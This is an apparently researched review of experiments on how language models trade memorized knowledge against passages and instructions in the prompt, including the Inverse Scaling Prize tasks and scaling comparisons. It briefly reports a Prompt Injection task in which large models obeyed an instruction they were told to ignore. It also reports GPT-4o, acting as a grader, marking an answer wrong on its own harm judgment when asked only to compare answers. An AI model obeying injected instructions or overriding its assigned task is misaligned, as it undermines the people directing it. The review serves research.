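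The models rarely repeated a wrong memorized answer when the passage contradicted it. Averaged over the six collections, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters repeated its memorized answer in 1.6% of conflicts, gave the passage's answer in 77.0% and gave some other answer in 21.3%. For Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, the figures were 2.2%, 77.4% and 20.6%. These correspond to memorization ratios of about 2% and 3%. Of 100 "other" answers that Kortukov and colleagues checked by hand, 42 were in the wrong format and 23 were correct, so many of these answers were not reading errors.

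Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. That conclusion seems too broad, because two of their choices make models more likely to follow the document. First, they kept only the questions a model got wrong. A wrong answer is often little more than a guess, so this probably selects questions on which the model's memorized answer is weakly held. Second, they tried 30 wordings of the instruction and used the most accurate one for each collection. For four of the six collections, that wording told the model to extract its answer directly from the context.

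Careless scoring can make a model seem to ignore the passage more often than it does. Exact string matching marks "0.5–1.4 m" wrong if the answer key says "50–140 cm". The question then enters the conflict set even though the model's answer was correct, and when the model repeats that answer, it appears to have ignored the passage. With exact matching and no filtering, the rate at which Llama 2 kept its original answers on TriviaQA rose from 3.4% to 9.2%.

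Across the six collections, Llama 2 was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a mistaken answer from memory if the passage happened to mention it. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. For example, a model asked about the main performer at the Super Bowl halftime show answered Beyoncé from memory. It kept that answer after being given a passage that named Coldplay as the headline act but also mentioned Beyoncé as a guest.

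To test whether the mention caused the mistake, they inserted the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text". On average, Llama 2 then kept its answer in 9.5% of conflicts instead of 1.6%, and Mixtral in 7.4% instead of 2.2%. Some of this increase may have nothing to do with memory, because a model might sometimes answer with any name placed just before the question. But if the effect is mostly due to memory, it helps explain why models keep their memorized answers more often when the prompt presents both sides, since such a prompt always contains the memorized answer.

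### Answering before reading

In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent instruction-tuned models on 450 questions from PopQA, a public question set mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one version, he put a false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In another, the model first answered the question from memory. In the next message, he told it that a new source disagreed, gave the same false sentence and repeated the question.

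The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last two columns split the second version's results by the subject's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | False sentence alone | After answering first | Most obscure third | Most famous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
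| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Four of the five models accepted a bare assertion at least 96% of the time, so a long, persuasive passage isn't always necessary. However, many of the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested resisted a single false sentence. The form of the question probably explains part of the difference. Jeripity Venkata always asked a direct question, and the two largest Qwen3 models in the earlier experiment also almost never gave the memorized capital when asked directly.

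The subject's fame made almost no difference to the results for Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini when they saw only the false sentence. These models may still have remembered facts about famous subjects more strongly, since a stronger prior changes little when the evidence far outweighs it. When the models answered first, the gap between obscure and famous subjects was about 24 points for Claude and GPT-5.5. Llama's gap was 22.7 points with the sentence alone (94.7% for obscure subjects and 72.0% for famous ones), and it grew to 31 points when Llama answered first.

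DeepSeek's 53.4% needs a correction because the model gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases. It kept its own answer in only about 21%.

Answering first makes a model harder to persuade. It also puts the model's answer in the prompt, much like the name under "Unrelated text" in the experiment by Kortukov and colleagues, but mentioning the answer had little effect by itself on GPT-5.5 and Claude, the two models with the clearest change. When a single message reminded them of their earlier answer and then gave the false sentence, GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. The larger drop came only when the answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. That version also announced a disagreement, which the single message did not, so either change could be responsible.

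Without any false sentence in the prompt, the models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so when they resisted a false sentence, they often kept an answer that was also wrong. Llama kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. In the version with the single reminder, it accepted the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. In the other four models, these two rates differed by less than 5 percentage points. Llama's result supports the suspicion that Kortukov and colleagues, by keeping only wrong answers, had selected memories that were easy to displace.

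Comparing these five models can't show whether size matters, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published parameter counts for theirs, and the five differ in many ways besides size.

### Telling the model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata also gave the models 100 of the questions with explicit instructions about which source to use. When told to use only the document, all five gave its false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer for 6% of the questions, Claude for 8%, Gemini for 12%, Llama for 51% and DeepSeek for 71%. Gemini had barely resisted the document earlier, even after committing to an answer, but this instruction was enough to make it rely on memory. The instruction was much less effective with Llama and DeepSeek.

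Sun and colleagues compared a wider set of tasks. Their passage-only and own-knowledge tasks resemble these two instructions. In the others, the model had to copy a sentence from a passage, combine a passage with its own knowledge, or give an answer that reflected two conflicting passages. All but the copying task used multiple-choice questions.

The questions were built around each model's existing beliefs. The passage for each question had three versions. One agreed with the model's answer, one contradicted it plausibly and one contradicted it implausibly. If a model believed that a boulder had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, for example, the plausible alternative was the gravitational pull of Mars and the implausible one was a dance party. On the own-knowledge task, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the model's earlier answer, even if other answers were also acceptable.

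The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five open models on two of the tasks.

| Model | Passage only: passage agrees | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict | Own knowledge: passage agrees | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
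| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Every model did worse on both tasks when the passage contradicted what the model had memorized. On the passage-only task, memorized knowledge interfered with the models' use of the passage. On the own-knowledge task, the passage led models to abandon answers they had previously given consistently, and plausible passages caused most of the decline. GPT-5.2 had the steepest fall of the six models when the contradiction was plausible, but it lost only 17 points when the contradiction was implausible.

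Sun and colleagues then added an explanation of why the plausible answer was right. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's passage-only accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% and cut its own-knowledge accuracy from 25.7% to 4.1%. Repeating the plain passage to about the same length also improved passage-only answers, but it drew models away from their own knowledge less than the explanation did. Because the model and the disputed fact stayed the same, these results are the most direct support here for the idea that a well-argued passage influences a model more than a bare contradiction does.

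Reporting both answers was the hardest task. The five open models selected exactly the two right options in at most 2.1% of cases when a plausible passage contradicted their belief and the instructions asked them to combine the passage with their own knowledge. Their F1 scores were much higher, at 32% to 62%. F1 gives partial credit by balancing the share of chosen options that are right against the share of right options that are chosen. A model that always chose only one of the two right options would score 67%, so a fairly high F1 score does not show that a model detected the disagreement.

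Memorized knowledge can also interfere when a model grades another model's answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers against a reference and told it to assume that the reference was right. One passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and the model being graded had repeated this advice along with the expected answer. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the treatments were harmful, even though it had been asked only to compare the two answers. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human graders reached 0.90 with each other.

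### Do larger models yield more or less?

The table includes a smaller and a larger model from each of two families, Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, with opposite results. When the contradiction was plausible, Qwen2.5-14B followed the passage more than Qwen2.5-7B did, both when it was supposed to and when it was not. OLMo2-13B followed the passage less than OLMo2-7B did on both tasks.

Neither pair allows a clean comparison, because Sun and colleagues built a separate set of questions for each model. The smaller OLMo2 had 177 questions and the larger had 456, while the two Qwen models had 6,217 and 4,250. The larger OLMo2 also scored only 25.9% on the passage-only task without a conflict, about what random guessing among four options would give. Its low score under conflict is therefore weak evidence that it favors memorized knowledge over the passage.

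Other evidence suggests that larger models yield more to evidence in the prompt. *ConflictBank* is a much bigger test, with 553,000 question-and-answer pairs and 7 million claims with supporting evidence. According to *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded language models are, *ConflictBank* found that larger models were more susceptible to knowledge conflicts than smaller ones in the same family. The larger models also favoured evidence that came later in the prompt. "Susceptible" could mean that a conflict persuades a model or merely confuses it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) describes the result more specifically, as greater susceptibility to conflicting evidence.

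Kortukov and colleagues report that Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with substituted names. When Si's group applied Longpre's method to the GPT-3 family, larger models switched to the passage's answer more often. Longpre and colleagues had found the reverse in T5. The two families may differ because Longpre's T5 models had memorized many answers while learning the task itself.

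FaithEval, another benchmark, would need separate scores for its three parts before it could help show how model size affects reliance on memory. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a system for testing model safety, includes FaithEval's 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. Some contexts lack the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". Some contradict themselves, and the model should report the conflict. The rest contain a false premise that the model should follow. Only this last group sets memory against the prompt. A model that always copied an answer from the context would do well on it and badly on the other two, so a single accuracy figure could hide a change in how much the model relies on its memory.

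Hu and Ramachandran compared model sizes in the most detail, testing four Qwen3 models on 150 situations such as booking a meeting room. Each prompt contained a current calendar entry naming Room B and an outdated note naming Room A. The calendar was the authority, so Room B was always the right choice. They tested four versions of the note, each meant to look more credible than the last, for instance by having a more recent date. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

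| Qwen3 model | Plain outdated note | Second version | Third version | Most credible version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The largest model never followed the plain note and always followed the most credible one, which was dated later than the calendar entry. The smallest model followed the plain note more often than the largest did, and the most credible note less often.

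A second experiment separately varied the date, the label, the order and the source's apparent authority. Dating the note later than the calendar entry increased reliance on the note by 26 points in the smallest model and 56 in the largest. A one-day difference was enough, and larger gaps added little. The larger models read the dates correctly when asked about them directly, so their mistake was not a failure to understand the prompt.

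It is debatable whether relying on the note was a mistake. Someone who finds a calendar entry for Room B and a note from the following day naming Room A could reasonably go to Room A. Hu and Ramachandran count this as a failure because they had decided the calendar was authoritative. When they marked the calendar entry as authoritative in the prompt, and the note was one day newer, reliance on the note fell by 42 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 33 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. It fell by 6 points in the smallest model and did not fall in the second smallest. Stating clearly which source to trust therefore had more effect on the larger models.

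Putting the outdated note first made the smallest Qwen3 model more likely to follow it and the two largest less likely. This fits the *ConflictBank* finding that larger models favour later evidence. In the Llama family, the two larger models were also less likely to follow a note that came first, but order had no clear effect on the smallest.

The experiment shows which cues larger models follow when two parts of the prompt conflict. None of these results measures the strength of parametric knowledge, because the meeting was invented and both candidate rooms came from the prompt, so no model could have learned the answer in training. A model that responds strongly to dates could still rely either heavily or only slightly on what it memorized.

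Hu and Ramachandran also ran a smaller test with real facts, using RGB, a public benchmark for answering questions from retrieved text. Without any retrieved text in the prompt, the 0.6-billion-parameter model answered 4% of the questions correctly and the 8-billion-parameter model 41%. But the larger model was no better at resisting wrong information in the prompt, giving the wrong answer 83% of the time, compared with 81% for the smaller model.

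Qwen3 must have abandoned many answers it knew. It could answer 41% of the questions unaided, but it failed to follow the wrong information on only 17%. Even if it knew the answers to all of that 17%, it gave up the right answer on at least 24 of every 41 questions it knew, or about 59%. Its extra knowledge did little to stop it from following the wrong information on this test, whereas in the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, larger Qwen3 models reverted to memorized capitals more often than smaller ones.

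### Longer prompts

Prompt length also affects how much models rely on memory rather than context. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 300 questions each, chosen because the model gave one consistent answer from memory. They supplied a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Both models did worse when the passage contradicted their memorized answer. The gap widened with length, up to 10 points in Llama, and both models gave their memorized answers more often as the prompt grew.

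Fu and colleagues interpret this as a growing reliance on parametric knowledge, but the memory may not have any more influence than before. A passage buried in a long text is harder to find, and if the model draws less evidence from it, the model will answer from memory more often even though the memory is no stronger. Their scoring can't distinguish these explanations because it counts only answers that match either the memory or the passage. The result also concerns much longer prompts than those of Fouilhé and colleagues, who found that inserting a short stretch of plant biology made some models follow the context more.

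Fu and colleagues tried STRING, a method that helps a model find things in long prompts by changing how it represents the distance between tokens. STRING improved answers that the model had to take from the context, but reduced accuracy on questions where the context was no help and the model needed its memory.

Another test measured whether models could combine memorized knowledge with information in the prompt. A typical question asked for the favourite thing of the person who wrote a certain book. The model had to recall the author from memory and then find that person's favourite thing in a long text. With three random facts added to the text, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 77.0% at 7 billion parameters to 85.6% at 14 billion and 98.9% at 72 billion. Llama 3.1 barely improved with size, scoring 74.4% at 8 billion parameters and 74.7% at 70 billion.

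## Tasks on which larger models followed instructions less well

A model has no good reason to rely on memory when the prompt gives an explicit instruction, such as to treat pi as 462. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022, collected several tasks with such instructions on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Its organizers published the full results in 2023. The models tested are now old, and many of the trends have reversed in later ones, but the contest is still the best-known evidence that models can follow memorized text over instructions more often as they get larger.

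### How the contest worked

Researchers at New York University, the AI safety organization FAR AI and several other institutions ran the contest and offered up to $250,000 in prizes. Their launch post, *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize*, explains why they expected to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Developers train a model to predict text, and its predictions improve steadily with scale. If the training goal or text is flawed in some way, better training should make the model behave worse in that respect. Such a task is therefore a sign that predicting text well differs from doing what people want.

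*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the contest, which drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Each consisted of at least 300 prompts with correct answers and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. Entrants could revise and resubmit first-round tasks, and *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) counts over eighty unique submissions. Eleven tasks won a third prize of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, partly because many entries did not show that failing the task would matter in real use.

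Entrants searched for tasks on which larger models performed worse, so the eleven winning tasks can't be used to estimate how common such tasks are. Entrants could also have picked prompts that happened to cause failures only in GPT-3. The organizers guarded against this by testing the entries on models that entrants could not use themselves.

| Series | Developer | Parameters | Role in the contest | Training beyond text prediction |
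|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Open to entrants | None |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 350 million to 175 billion | Open to entrants | None |
| GPT-3 FeedME | OpenAI | 350 million to 175 billion | Open to entrants | On model outputs that people rated highly |
| OPT | Meta | 125 million to 175 billion | Open to entrants | None |
| Anthropic LM | Anthropic | 1.6 million to 51.5 billion | Held out | None |
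| Anthropic Context Distilled | Anthropic | 12.6 million to 51.5 billion | Held out | To imitate the base model when prompted to act as a helpful chatbot |
| Anthropic RLHF | Anthropic | 12.6 million to 51.5 billion | Held out | To maximize predicted human ratings |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 44 million to 280 billion | Held out | None |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 400 million to 70 billion | Held out | None |
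| PaLM | Google | 1 billion to 540 billion | Added afterwards | None |

OpenAI also sent results for GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version of it on five of the winning tasks, but did not disclose the size of either model.

McKenzie and colleagues plot performance against training compute, measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training took. The models in the contest ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23. Where a developer had not published a figure, they used a standard approximation:

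training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, the largest Chinchilla model took about as much compute to train as the largest Gopher model. It has a quarter of the parameters, but DeepMind trained it on about four times as much text. McKenzie and colleagues call a model "larger" if it took more training compute, whether from more parameters or more text. This matters when comparing their results with experiments that measure size by parameter count alone.

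A task can show inverse scaling because its answer key is wrong. A set of true-or-false questions with the labels switched would almost certainly show it, because better models would disagree with the key more often. The organizers therefore had contract workers answer at least 50 randomly chosen prompts from each winning task. On all three tasks described below, the workers agreed with the official answer every time, so the intended reading of these prompts was clear to people.

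### A score that compares two completions

The models did not write answers to these tasks. For each prompt, the entrant supplied two possible completions, one correct and one incorrect, and the scoring program looked up the probability that the model gave to each. It then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one:

score = p(correct completion) ÷ [p(correct completion) + p(incorrect completion)]

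The model gets a prompt right if its score is above 50%, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This method suits base models, which often ramble in open-ended generation, and it avoids having to judge whether free-form answers are correct. But it ignores every other completion, just as the memorization ratio leaves out "other" answers.

Suppose the prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then gives its opening words, "Absence makes the heart grow". The table shows two invented models.

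| Invented model | Probability of "heavy" | Probability of "fonder" | Everything else | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.002% | 0.0005% | 99.9975% | 80% | Correct |
| Large | 15% | 60% | 25% | 20% | Wrong |

The small model's 80% looks decisive, but the model assigns both words a very low probability. If the two models wrote freely, the small one would continue with "heavy" about once in 50,000 attempts and the large one about once in seven. The large model is far more likely to do what the user asked, but the contest's method would record this as inverse scaling.

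These numbers are extreme, and small models probably gave the correct completions more probability than that. An accuracy curve can't show whether they did, because it depends only on which of the two completions is more probable. A falling curve means that the memorized completion has become more probable relative to the instructed one, but the instructed one's probability may also have risen.

### Memo Trap

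The prompt about absence, which will make most readers think of "fonder", comes from Memo Trap, a set of 936 examples by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu. Each example asks for a variation on a familiar text but supplies an opening that fits the original. In one part of the set, the prompt asks for a positive statement, but the memorized text is harmful, such as a racist Jim Crow law.

Most series' scores on Memo Trap fell steadily as compute increased. OPT and PaLM improved slightly at the largest sizes, but both started above 50% and ended below it. GPT-4 and its fine-tuned version also scored below 50%, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. GPT-4's compute is unknown, so it can't be used to extend any of the curves, but one of the most capable models of early 2023 still usually followed the proverb instead of the instruction. The series had different developers and training text, so the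 decline is unlikely to be due to one company's data.

The two options may not be a fair test. A model could follow the instruction by writing "fonder, and the suitcase heavy", but the probability it gives to that sentence counts toward "fonder", the wrong answer. McKenzie and colleagues point out this flaw and suggest adding a full stop to both options to show that the sentence ends there. The example they print already has the full stops, and they don't explain the discrepancy, so the flaw may affect only some of the prompts. It could exaggerate the decline if larger models are better at finding such endings, but it probably doesn't account for much of it, since the plain proverb must be far more common in training text than any extended version.

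### Resisting Correction

In Resisting Correction, by Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman, the model only has to copy text. The prompt tells it to repeat the input and gives examples of sentences copied exactly. The prompt then gives a sentence with an error, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." It also includes the start of the copy, stopping just before the misspelled word, so the model must choose between "prios" and "priors". Other sentences among the 7,344 examples contain a grammatical error or a famous quotation with one word changed.

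Small models usually copied the error, and larger ones corrected it more often. Even in the original results, the accuracy of PaLM, OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla showed signs of rising again at the largest sizes. Only Chinchilla recovered fully, with its largest model more accurate than its smallest. McKenzie and colleagues show one example in which GPT-4 corrected the spelling, but they had GPT-4's overall accuracy for only five tasks, and this was not one of them.

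The decline was steeper in the Anthropic RLHF and GPT-3 FeedME series than in the base models. Developers had trained these two series further to make them more useful to people, which seems to have made them worse at following an instruction as simple as "repeat the input". One possible reason is that people who rate a model's writing tend to prefer correct spelling, so training on their ratings rewards it even when the task is to reproduce a misspelling. McKenzie and colleagues caution that Anthropic's tuned models were designed for input formatted as a dialogue but were given plain text. They do not mention a similar mismatch for the FeedME models, so it is harder to attribute those models' decline to formatting.

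In Anthropic LM, Gopher and Chinchilla, accuracy rose with the first additional examples of exact copying, then fell at the two largest numbers of examples, the larger of which was 72. If each example simply added evidence that the task was to copy exactly, accuracy should have kept rising or levelled off.

### Redefine

Redefine, by Xudong Shen, has 1,244 examples in which the prompt gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The options are 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one. In another problem of this type, from Wei and colleagues, the instructions are to view a number as text, without computing anything, and give the first digit of 998+109. The answer is 9, but someone who does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1.

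The curves are noisier than those for Memo Trap, but the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. Every series started above 50%, and more than half ended at or below it, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the two series whose largest models used the most training compute.

This task is the closest to what a person steering a model might really ask for, since contracts, codebases and board games all give ordinary words special meanings. McKenzie and colleagues mention a related experiment from outside the contest, in which Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2023) swapped two built-in Python functions, so that each name called the other function, and had models complete code under the new arrangement. Accuracy again fell as models got larger. This experiment did not have to show inverse scaling to win a prize, so it is useful support for the contest's result.

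### Is a stronger memory the reason?

McKenzie and colleagues call these strong-prior tasks and suggest that larger models draw more heavily on what they learned in training and so rely less on the prompt. They put a fourth task, Prompt Injection, in the same group, although large models did poorly on it because they were too ready to obey a later instruction that the prompt had told them to ignore, not because they fell back on memory.

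The explanation combines two claims, that larger models have memorized more text and that they rely less on the prompt. The first is well established. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in which models ten times larger memorized roughly 19% more of the training data. A falling score in the contest doesn't show that larger models also rely less on the prompt. Testing that would require measuring the odds of "fonder" against "heavy" with and without the instruction at each model size, and McKenzie and colleagues report results only for prompts that include the instruction.

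Wei and colleagues ran the original prompts on PaLM and used the contest's scoring. The exact accuracies they published help to work out what was happening.

| PaLM parameters | Training tokens | Memo Trap | Resisting Correction | Redefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 billion | 54.6% | 92.6% | 71.5% |
| 8 billion | 780 billion | 33.5% | 72.8% | 64.7% |
| 62 billion | 780 billion | 31.0% | 76.7% | 56.7% |
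| 540 billion | 780 billion | 40.2% | 82.7% | 44.1% |

On Memo Trap, the smallest PaLM model did little better than chance, so it had little skill at following the instruction for larger models to lose. It had probably not memorized most of the sayings, and so had no strong preference for either word, while the 8-billion-parameter model had probably memorized many of them. The same problem arises with the small models that "accepted" a false author because they had never learned the true one. Similarly, in the Redefine problem, a model that can't add 998 and 109 has no particular reason to answer 1.

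However, ignorance alone would give a score of 50%, and the smallest model scored 71.5% on Redefine and 92.6% on Resisting Correction. Copying may explain much of its success. The prompt contains the misspelled "prios" but not "priors", and the 4 in 462 but not the 3, so a model that favors whatever it has just read will do well on both tasks without understanding either instruction. The smallest Pythia model behaved this way on questions about capitals. On Resisting Correction, copying is what the user wants, so the small model is the better tool whatever the reason for its success. The reason matters more on Redefine, because a model that merely repeats a nearby digit would fail if the question required reasoning with the new definition.

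### More parameters or more text

The larger PaLM models had more training text as well as more parameters than the smallest one. Between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the training text grew almost twentyfold, from 40 billion to 780 billion tokens. All of the decline on Resisting Correction and nearly all of the decline on Memo Trap occurred at that step. From 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, the amount of text stayed the same, and accuracy rose by 7 points on Memo Trap and by 10 on Resisting Correction. Accuracy on Redefine kept falling, by 21 points, so it is the only one of the three tasks on which adding parameters alone made PaLM follow the instruction less.

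In other series, the decline on Memo Trap is tied to parameter count rather than the amount of training data. OpenAI trained all four GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, Anthropic trained each of its base models on 400 billion, and both series got steadily worse at the task as model size increased.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested Anthropic's base models at 15 points in training for each model size, from about 34 million tokens to the full 400 billion. On Memo Trap and Redefine, the small models tended to improve as training went on, while the large models improved at first and then got worse.

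One would expect performance to rise and then fall if a model first learns to make some use of an instruction, or at least of the words in it, and only later memorizes particular sayings and definitions firmly enough to override it. This explanation also fits the small models if they never reach the later stage, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Performance on Resisting Correction followed a different pattern. It fell for most model sizes, then jumped at around a billion tokens. For the largest model, it rose and fell once more before training ended, which a simple contest between memory and instruction wouldn't explain.

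### Strengthening the prompt

Adding evidence to the prompt, without changing the model, also tests the explanation. Wei and colleagues placed a single solved problem from the same task before each question. On Redefine, the largest PaLM model improved from 44.1% to 69.1%, while the smallest fell from 71.5% to 64.8%, and the downward trend with model size disappeared. With one example, the largest model could evidently use a new definition in many cases where it had not done so before, so its preference for the usual meaning was not very firm.

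That result did not hold in every case. McKenzie and colleagues gave examples to Gopher on Redefine and to Anthropic LM on Memo Trap. Performance improved at each size, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

The prompts also contain evidence for the wrong answer. "Absence makes the heart grow" is about the strongest possible cue for "fonder". Similarly, a half-copied sentence that is about to reach a misspelled word is a strong cue for the correct spelling. A model that completes the proverb is therefore following the last few words of the prompt over the instruction before them, which is not quite the same as relying on memory and ignoring the prompt. Such cues can matter a lot. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model gave the memorized capital when completing an unfinished sentence, but never when answering a question.

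This may help to explain a contradiction among the GPT-3 models. Larger ones did worse on Memo Trap, and the largest did worse than the smallest on Redefine, but larger ones adopted substituted names more often in the test by Si and colleagues. McKenzie and colleagues had worried that a model that can't accept a redefinition might also keep giving outdated answers when a search tool supplies newer information. The GPT-3 results suggest that the two abilities don't have to improve together, and that a poor score on Redefine is weak evidence about how well a model uses documents.

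### Memory as a distractor

Wei and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call speculative. They suggest that each contest task contains an easier "distractor" task that leads to the wrong answer. The distractor is reciting the saying in Memo Trap, writing the most likely continuation in Resisting Correction, and applying the common definition in Redefine. On this account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models master the distractor and do worse than guessing. Large models should eventually manage the real task and ignore the distractor.

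The distractor explanation is close to the strong-prior explanation, because the distractor on these tasks is the memorized answer, but the two predict different results at larger sizes. If models simply rely more on memory over the prompt as they grow, accuracy should keep falling, whereas the distractor explanation predicts that it will eventually rise again. McKenzie and colleagues thought accuracy on strong-prior tasks could move in either direction, because models might learn which prompts require closer attention to the instructions, or training might make memorized text increasingly dominant.

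The PaLM results only partly fit the distractor account. On Memo Trap, the smallest model was close to guessing and accuracy rose again at larger sizes, as the account predicts. But on Resisting Correction, the smallest model was right 92.6% of the time, far above chance. The smallest model also beat chance comfortably on Redefine, where accuracy was still falling at 540 billion parameters. Later evidence generally favors recovery. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that newer models mostly held steady or improved on the contest's tasks when given more room to reason.

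## What larger, later and reasoning models did on such tasks

PaLM's accuracy partly recovered on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction but not on Redefine, and its results on the other eight tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize were also mixed. Newer models that write out long reasoning before answering mostly handle the prize's tasks, but in 2025 several did badly when researchers altered a familiar problem or picture.

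### PaLM on the eleven tasks

Wei and colleagues ran all eleven winning tasks on four PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and took about 2,530 zettaFLOPs to train (one zettaFLOP is 10^21 operations), 4.5 times as much compute as the largest Chinchilla model. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell on four. So accuracy that fell with size in the contest doesn't necessarily keep falling in larger models.

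Memo Trap and Resisting Correction were among the six U-shaped tasks, while Redefine and Prompt Injection were among the four that still got worse. Even after the upturn on Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model did worse than tossing a coin. The labels are also rough. Wei and colleagues count Prompt Injection as declining, although the loss, a measure of error, fell from 2.2 to 1.7 between the two largest models.

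Putting one solved problem before each question helped the largest model on all three of the contest's memory tasks. Its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap and from 82.7% to 98.4% on Resisting Correction, along with the 25-point gain on Redefine. (An early version of the paper had Redefine still declining with an example in the prompt, because the contest's data release contained an error.)

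Those examples were chosen at random from the same task. Wei and colleagues also tried using the same example for every question, and then added written-out reasoning to it (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, fixed example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
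| Memo Trap, example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Resisting Correction, fixed example | 96.1 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Resisting Correction, example with reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Redefine, fixed example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Redefine, example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

The choice of example matters a lot. On Memo Trap, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 44.1% with random examples and 69.7% with the fixed one.

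For the rows with reasoning, Wei and colleagues let the model write freely and checked whether its final answer exactly matched the correct one, instead of comparing the probabilities of two given completions. The smallest model's 4.5% and 0.8% probably reflect an inability to reason in the required form rather than a greater reliance on memorized proverbs. For the larger models, the free-form test is harder than the original because it doesn't limit them to two options. The 62-billion-parameter model still passed it on Memo Trap 90.4% of the time, so it could carry out the instruction. It scored 31.0% on the original task, where the answer had to come straight after the opening of a famous quotation.

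Reasoning added much less on the other two tasks. On Resisting Correction, the three larger models were already accurate with the plain example, and their scores changed by less than 3 points. On Redefine, accuracy with reasoning rose with model size, but this was partly because the smaller models did worse with reasoning than with the plain example. The largest model gained only about 6 points.

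### Negated questions and memorized quotations

The distractor explanation fits some tasks better than others. In this explanation, as models get larger, they first learn to do an easier, wrong task and only later the right one.

It works well for Negation QA, the contest's set of negated questions. Suppose a question asks which of two animals is not a mammal. A model that knows which one is a mammal but makes no use of the word "not" will choose it and be wrong. Let a be the share of ordinary questions the model answers correctly, and n the share of negated questions on which "not" reverses its choice, as it should. With two options,

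accuracy on negated questions = n × a + (1 − n) × (1 − a)

In an invented example, a small model that guesses has a = 0.5 and scores 50% whatever n is. A medium-sized model with a = 0.8 and n = 0.1 scores 26%, and a large one with a = 0.9 and n = 0.9 scores 82%. PaLM's actual scores, from smallest to largest model, were 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0%. When the prompt included an example with reasoning, the largest model scored 89.0%.

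In this case, solving the wrong task is a step toward solving the right one, because a model has to know which animal is the mammal before it can choose the other. The same knowledge therefore lowers a mid-sized model's score but raises a large model's. Wei and colleagues allow for this, noting that the two tasks can help each other as well as compete.

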